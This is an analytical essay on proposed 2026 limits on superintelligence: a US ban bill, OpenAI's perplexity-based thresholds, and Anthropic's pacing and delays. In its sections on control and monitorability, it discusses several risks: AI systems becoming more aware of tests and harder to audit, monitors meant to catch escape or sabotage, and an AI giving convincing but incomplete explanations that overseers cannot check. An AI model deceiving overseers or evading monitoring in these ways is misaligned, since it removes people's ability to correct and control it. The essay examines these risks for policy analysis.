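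The catastrophe test is closer to what people fear, but nobody can run it. An evaluator can test separate skills, such as hacking or designing a pathogen, but must then judge whether together they would give a system the power to overthrow a government. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's skills would not. The judgement would be less certain for a much stronger system, and the only conclusive proof that it had this power would be the event the law is meant to prevent.

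The rule on hacking is much easier to apply, and Astra would almost certainly break it. Although the public version refuses nearly all requests for working attacks, the rule also covers developing a system and using it inside the company. The department also couldn't easily remove the dangerous part of the skill and keep the rest. The sponsors want it to remove the ability to conduct "unauthorized" cyberattacks, but an attack is unauthorized because the target hasn't given permission, and a model that can break into a browser for its maker can do the same for a criminal.

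The bill would therefore probably make Astra illegal even though it is not a superintelligence. A single precursor is enough, so in the near term what the bill bans would depend mostly on the precursor list and less on the definition of superintelligence.

### Schlangen's criticism

Del Schlangen's main complaint about the bill, published in Reason on 19 November, is that it would ban systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. Governments already ban some weapons on this basis, and nobody thinks the police should wait for a privately built nuclear bomb to explode. The comparison is weaker for precursors, because they have more legitimate uses than a bomb. A model that can speed up AI research does so by writing and correcting code, which millions of people want it to do.

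Schlangen also argues that, by the sponsors' own description of current models, the leading companies would violate the bill as soon as it took effect. The sponsors claim in their press release that these models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". He adds that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, only once and never defines it.

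He cites a November estimate by METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, AI use raised the pace by more than half. People could disagree about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but a doubling of overall progress driven largely by automation would meet Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. METR's estimate covers a narrower kind of progress, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold, but it is evidence that the acceleration is not minor.

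Schlangen thinks the word "automate" covers current models without any need to argue over "greatly". This is less certain than he suggests. If "automate" means automating the whole process, from choosing a question to judging the answer, no public evidence shows that a model can do it. If automating any part is enough, the rule covers almost every coding assistant, and arguably some much older software. A court would have to choose between these readings, with prison sentences at stake.

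The sponsors may not regard the effect on today's AI as a flaw. Casar has said that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. If so, Schlangen's objection is to a real drawback of the policy. The rule would forbid not only research that makes models more dangerous but also the kind of automated alignment research that Chen and colleagues carried out.

The penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly rather than intentionally. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Developers can't predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce, so a company whose last model fell just short of a precursor would have trouble claiming it was unaware of the risk in training a stronger one. Cautious companies would therefore stop somewhat short of the legal limit. Supporters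 of the bill would consider this sensible caution under uncertainty, while critics would object that an unclear limit deters lawful research.

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had already answered the complaint about vague definitions in September. It cites Roman Yampolskiy for the point that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and adds that waiting for proof that a system is superintelligent could mean acting too late. This is a good argument for giving a regulator discretion, as governments do with new medicines, but a weaker one for long prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the department interpret the broad terms and reserving prison for people who defy its published rules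 or orders.

### What AI researchers said about red lines

Researchers had identified the same difficulty before anyone drafted the bill. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that contributes to building better AI. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

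Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines. The study defines a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often making the comparison unprompted.

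The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal networks and recommendations. One person developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model sorted the interviews by position on questions such as red lines. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the count.

The most important difficulty is what the study calls the specification problem. An interviewee who works on forecasting said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent. Suppose a law banned any model that could complete 80 of 100 set research tasks. An inspector could apply it easily, but a developer could train a model to stop at 79 or divide the tasks between two models. An honest developer might cross the line with a model that hardly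 sped up research, because a shortage of computing power was holding its researchers back. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a limit.

The American bill makes the opposite choice. Its phrase "greatly accelerate" describes the danger well, and a developer can't avoid it by having its model fail one test question, but nobody can say exactly when a model meets it. The sponsors would leave the details to the department, which could write precise tests and replace them as models changed. Several interviewees wanted rules that could adapt in this way, but one former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A department that can move the line will face pressure to move it whenever a valuable model comes close, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their own rules.

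The interviewees also disagreed about timing. One warned that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. Another thought AI might automate AI research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". His view has some support, since Claude took over almost all of Anthropic's research coding during 2025 without a catastrophe. Supporters of a precursor ban would reply that the danger comes later, once automated research has produced something that people can't stop.

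Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected public release. The bill is well drafted on this point because it covers use inside a company as well as sales. Its precursor rule would still need something like the transparency the interviewees preferred, since an inspector who can't see inside a company can't tell how much of its research is done by AI. The rule would depend on evidence like METR's November estimate.

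### Where the bills stand

The American bill was unlikely to pass from the start. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November. In early November it was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

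Sobel faces a different obstacle, because the British government controls most of the time for debate in the House of Commons, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without its help. A British ban could matter more than the country's size suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's parent company could move the work to the United States, so the effect of a ban in either country would depend a good deal on what the other did.

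Since the elections Casar has been promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he proposed on the podcast *Machine Gods* and thought might win some Republican votes. He said it would apply until people have better control of the situation, making it conditional, unlike the permanent ban in the September bill. It would also not have to define superintelligence.

The skinny bill would still have to define what it bans. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If the bill used those words, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step, even if AI did everything else. If it copied "greatly accelerate" from the September bill, it could ban what the leading companies do every day, and they would oppose it for that reason. A workable rule would probably have to set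 a minimum share of the research that people must do themselves, or a limit on how fast it may go, and inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records to check either.

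## OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed laws to slow AI development. A few hours later, according to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they ask all developers to agree on how far AI may exceed people.

Altman and Brockman propose two principles for common standards. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as people's own abilities grew and as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increased. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Graduated safety levels already work this way, but these thresholds would apply to every company. Altman and Brockman complain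 that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Aligned but beyond control

Most safety frameworks treat a model as acceptable once its safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman write that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify going further.

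A system that pursues its developers' aims should stop when they tell it to, but people also need to know when to tell it. Suppose a government asks an aligned superintelligence to redesign the electricity grid, and the plan runs to ten million pages. Officials can approve it, reject it or ask for a summary. To find out whether it has a consequence they would have refused, they would have to ask the system itself or another one like it. They could still reject the plan but would have little basis for deciding whether to, which is close to Aguirre's worry about leaders who end up approving whatever their AI advises.

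One reply is that developers could make human control one of the system's aims. The system would then explain its plans in terms people could follow, and hold back when it couldn't. If "perfectly aligned" includes this, the system would limit itself without outside limits. But people could not check this, because a system that gave convincing but incomplete explanations would look the same to them. So the claim is most persuasive as a point about evidence, that people can't confirm perfect alignment in something they don't understand. It doesn't show that control would be impossible.

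It also assumes that losing control would be bad even if the AI had good aims, and not everyone agrees. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that AI executives are pushing back against the view, which they attribute to people at Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Jan Leike of Anthropic rejects that view. Mowshowitz sees no good plan for keeping control of a superintelligence and concludes that the alternative is to not build one.

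The claim that alignment is not enough when people can't understand a system fits awkwardly with the rule for raising the limit. If the claim is true, greater confidence in alignment techniques shouldn't justify a wider gap in understanding. Altman and Brockman could answer that today's limit should be low partly because alignment is unreliable, and that better alignment would justify raising it to the point where people can no longer understand the system. Beyond that point, only better understanding should justify raising it, but they don't draw this distinction.

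### Perplexity as a scale

A common limit needs a common scale, and eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, then train it further to draw out particular skills. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training.

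To calculate it, a developer notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, the typical probability per token, is 1/4. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens, and the log-perplexity is about 1.39. A better model that gave every right token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

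Pachocki gives approximate log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability of the right token. He doesn't specify the base, so the conversion assumes the usual natural logarithm.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What it could do | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
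| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | A later model, not named | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected next | Unknown | 50% to 51% |

These small steps compound over a long text. On these figures, the model at 0.76 would assign the correct version of a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

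Pachocki prefers perplexity to tests of particular skills because those tests become less useful as models improve. GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. He also thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so perplexity would work as a measure regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

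Pachocki expects AI to do much of it. For more than a year OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics, and the results changed suddenly when it upgraded to the model at 0.76. He thinks research on pretraining could produce a similar "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. He writes that AI should also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to allow pretraining to advance at full speed. This judgement from OpenAI's chief scientist is significant because the company had predicted earlier in 2026 that its safeguards would scale with capability.

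A limit on perplexity also avoids the main weakness of a cap on computing, which is that better algorithms loosen the cap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment making this point by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. A developer can also calculate perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run when it reaches the limit.

### What perplexity leaves out

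Pachocki admits four faults in the measure. One is that companies test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 240 on a 1,200-byte file, but one company splits the file into 240 tokens and the other into 300. The first model scores 1.0 per token and the second 0.8, although they predict equally well. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who suggests measuring the loss per byte. Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He could make that comparison only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and had access to OpenAI's test data.

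Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator therefore can't start from a danger, such as designing a pathogen, and work back to the score at which it begins. The first limit would be a guess about how much unforeseen ability is tolerable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers make the narrower point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

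Perplexity's most serious fault as a safety limit is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed all of that progress. OpenAI therefore proposes to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which brings back the problems with tests of skills.

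Finally, part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose the minimum on OpenAI's code were 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of it. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps between safety checks.

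A binding limit would also give developers a reason to distort the measurement. OpenAI had no such reason because it has always wanted a low score. If a low score stopped development, a developer would want a higher one, and could get it by leaving some of the relevant material out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards. Inspectors would then have to examine the whole training process, and the limit would lose the apparent simplicity of a single number.

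### Why monitorability comes first

Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, as happened quickly with GPT-6 Astra.

Monitorability is a sensible place to start because developers rely on monitoring to judge alignment and to notice an escape. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be more aware of tests and harder to audit with current methods. One milestone he suggests would justify going further is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

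Such a successor might do well in a hidden-error exercise like the one Bowkis and colleagues propose. That would be good evidence against sabotage, but it wouldn't resolve the concern behind the first principle, because an automatic monitor might catch every forbidden action without helping people understand the system's permitted plans. In the grid example, the monitor could confirm that the AI had hidden nothing, but the officials would still be approving ten million pages they couldn't assess.

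### No number, enforcer or date

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one, PYMNTS reports. He forecasts that the next surprising abilities will appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, and he asks only that developers agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

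InfoCom points out that Altman and Brockman's 30 November post still leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, because the scores come from private code.

The missing date matters because the leading models keep improving while the companies talk. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the company's next internal model. If the companies negotiate a limit after the strongest model exists, they will be tempted to set it just beyond that model.

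Rivals may also struggle to make such an agreement. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman hopes that discussion of perplexity will help companies carry out the voluntary White House accord they signed that month. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that thought its competitors were about to pass the limit could leave.

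### Slowing down without stopping

By then, slowing AI development had become a rival policy to prohibition. In July 2026 an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, who wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

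In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities to give risk prevention time to keep up. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express quotes his estimate that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

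His second essay turned this into five principles for legislation, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. If a model reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

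| Plan | How it slows development | Length of delay | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, July | Verified international deal and open research | Until 2040 | Governments |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators and agreed limits on the rate of progress | A year or two | Companies, with government help |
| Amodei, November | Waiting periods and power to block unsafe models | 60 to 90 days for each major advance, or longer | A regulator |
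| OpenAI, November | Common limits that rise as safeguards improve | Not stated | Not stated |

Amodei's November plan is weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because it sets no limit on how far AI may exceed people. But it covers more of the practical questions, and it would take the final decision about a model away from the company that built it, which Altman and Brockman don't propose.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

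### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

To protect its weights better and improve alignment, Anthropic chose to put off pretraining its next model. It had planned to begin in November and now expects to start in January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. Mynavi News reports that smaller experiments continued and that Anthropic would wait longer if the improvements were not ready by January.

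Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay, so it is evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage for safety without a rule requiring it. It is weak evidence of what a company would do if a longer delay might let a rival overtake it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the length of the delay. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. According to the blog, the company had already told investors about the delay in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

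Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research may go ahead, though the company decides which work counts as safety research.

How much a waiting period slows development depends on how much better the new model is at research. During the wait, staff can keep working with the previous model. If research with the old model runs at speed s₁ and with the new one at speed s₂, a wait of w days delays the next model by

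w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

If the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it twice as fast, each day of waiting delays the next model by a quarter of a day. Anthropic's 14 days would then delay it by three and a half days, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would delay it by 15 to 23. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, Amodei's longer wait would delay the next model by 54 to 81 days.

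So the rule would have little effect on ordinary progress but a large one if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which Amodei wants to prevent. If each model helped to build the next, there could be no more than about four to six generations a year, but a single generation might bring a very large gain. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says in Common Dreams that nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The regulator could meet his objection by using its power to extend the wait.

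### Miotti's objection

Miotti wrote in September that slowing the path to superintelligence, as the company heads had called for, would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. If nobody can control a superintelligence, delaying it leaves people just as helpless. Defenders of pacing reply that safeguards need time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that delay gives society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

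The disagreement is about whether the risk falls during the delay. Suppose building superintelligence at the earliest possible date would carry a 40% chance of extinction. The table shows the chance of extinction after each delay under three invented assumptions about safety research.

| Delay | Research does not reduce the risk | Risk halves every five years | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
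| Six weeks | 40% | 39% | 37% |
| Two years | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Ten years | 40% | 10% | 0.04% |

Miotti is right if the second column is true. Amodei's hopes for a year or two require something like the last column. The AI Futures Project's view is closer to the middle column. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its researcher Eli Lifland doubts that scientists are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate, and resume slowly only if China refused.

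Extra time also helps only if developers stop when it runs out before the safeguards are ready. A waiting period ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything, so Miotti's objection is stronger against it than against a rule that blocks a model until its safeguards are adequate, as Amodei's last principle and OpenAI's thresholds would. But two other AI Futures researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue in an essay cited by Common Dreams that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so regulators who approve models one at a time might only legitimize dangerous development. Their argument applies equally to OpenAI's second principle and Amodei's plan.

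Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can do so, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included China. If Amodei objects to stopping mainly because rivals would carry on, he might accept a ban that bound them too. If he thinks even a worldwide pause would be a mistake, he disagrees with Miotti about the danger itself.

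### A limit that can rise

A limit that can be raised may still be a prohibition. Aguirre's cap on computing and the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence both allow later changes, but they are prohibitions because the developer who wants to go further doesn't get to decide whether the conditions have been met.

OpenAI's wording does not yet separate those roles. Altman and Brockman call the proper distance between human and artificial intelligence a question "that society must answer", but they do not say how society would answer it. If the leading companies set the limit, interpret the monitoring results and raise the limit when they feel more confident, the proposal will work as another graduated level. It would still improve on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it would bind competitors and cover general intelligence.

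The reference to growing human abilities could weaken the limit further. If it means people getting better at understanding AI through education or new science, the limit would rise slowly. But if people count as more capable whenever they have better AI tools, each new model would help justify a more capable successor. An official with an AI summary of the ten-million-page plan can do more than one without it, but may be no better at judging whether the summary leaves something out.

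Under the strictest reading, the limit would hold for as long as monitoring remained inadequate, even for decades. OpenAI would then have proposed a conditional ban on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, which suggests that they accept this possibility. To make this a commitment, they would have to name the score at which OpenAI will stop and let someone outside the company decide when it may continue.
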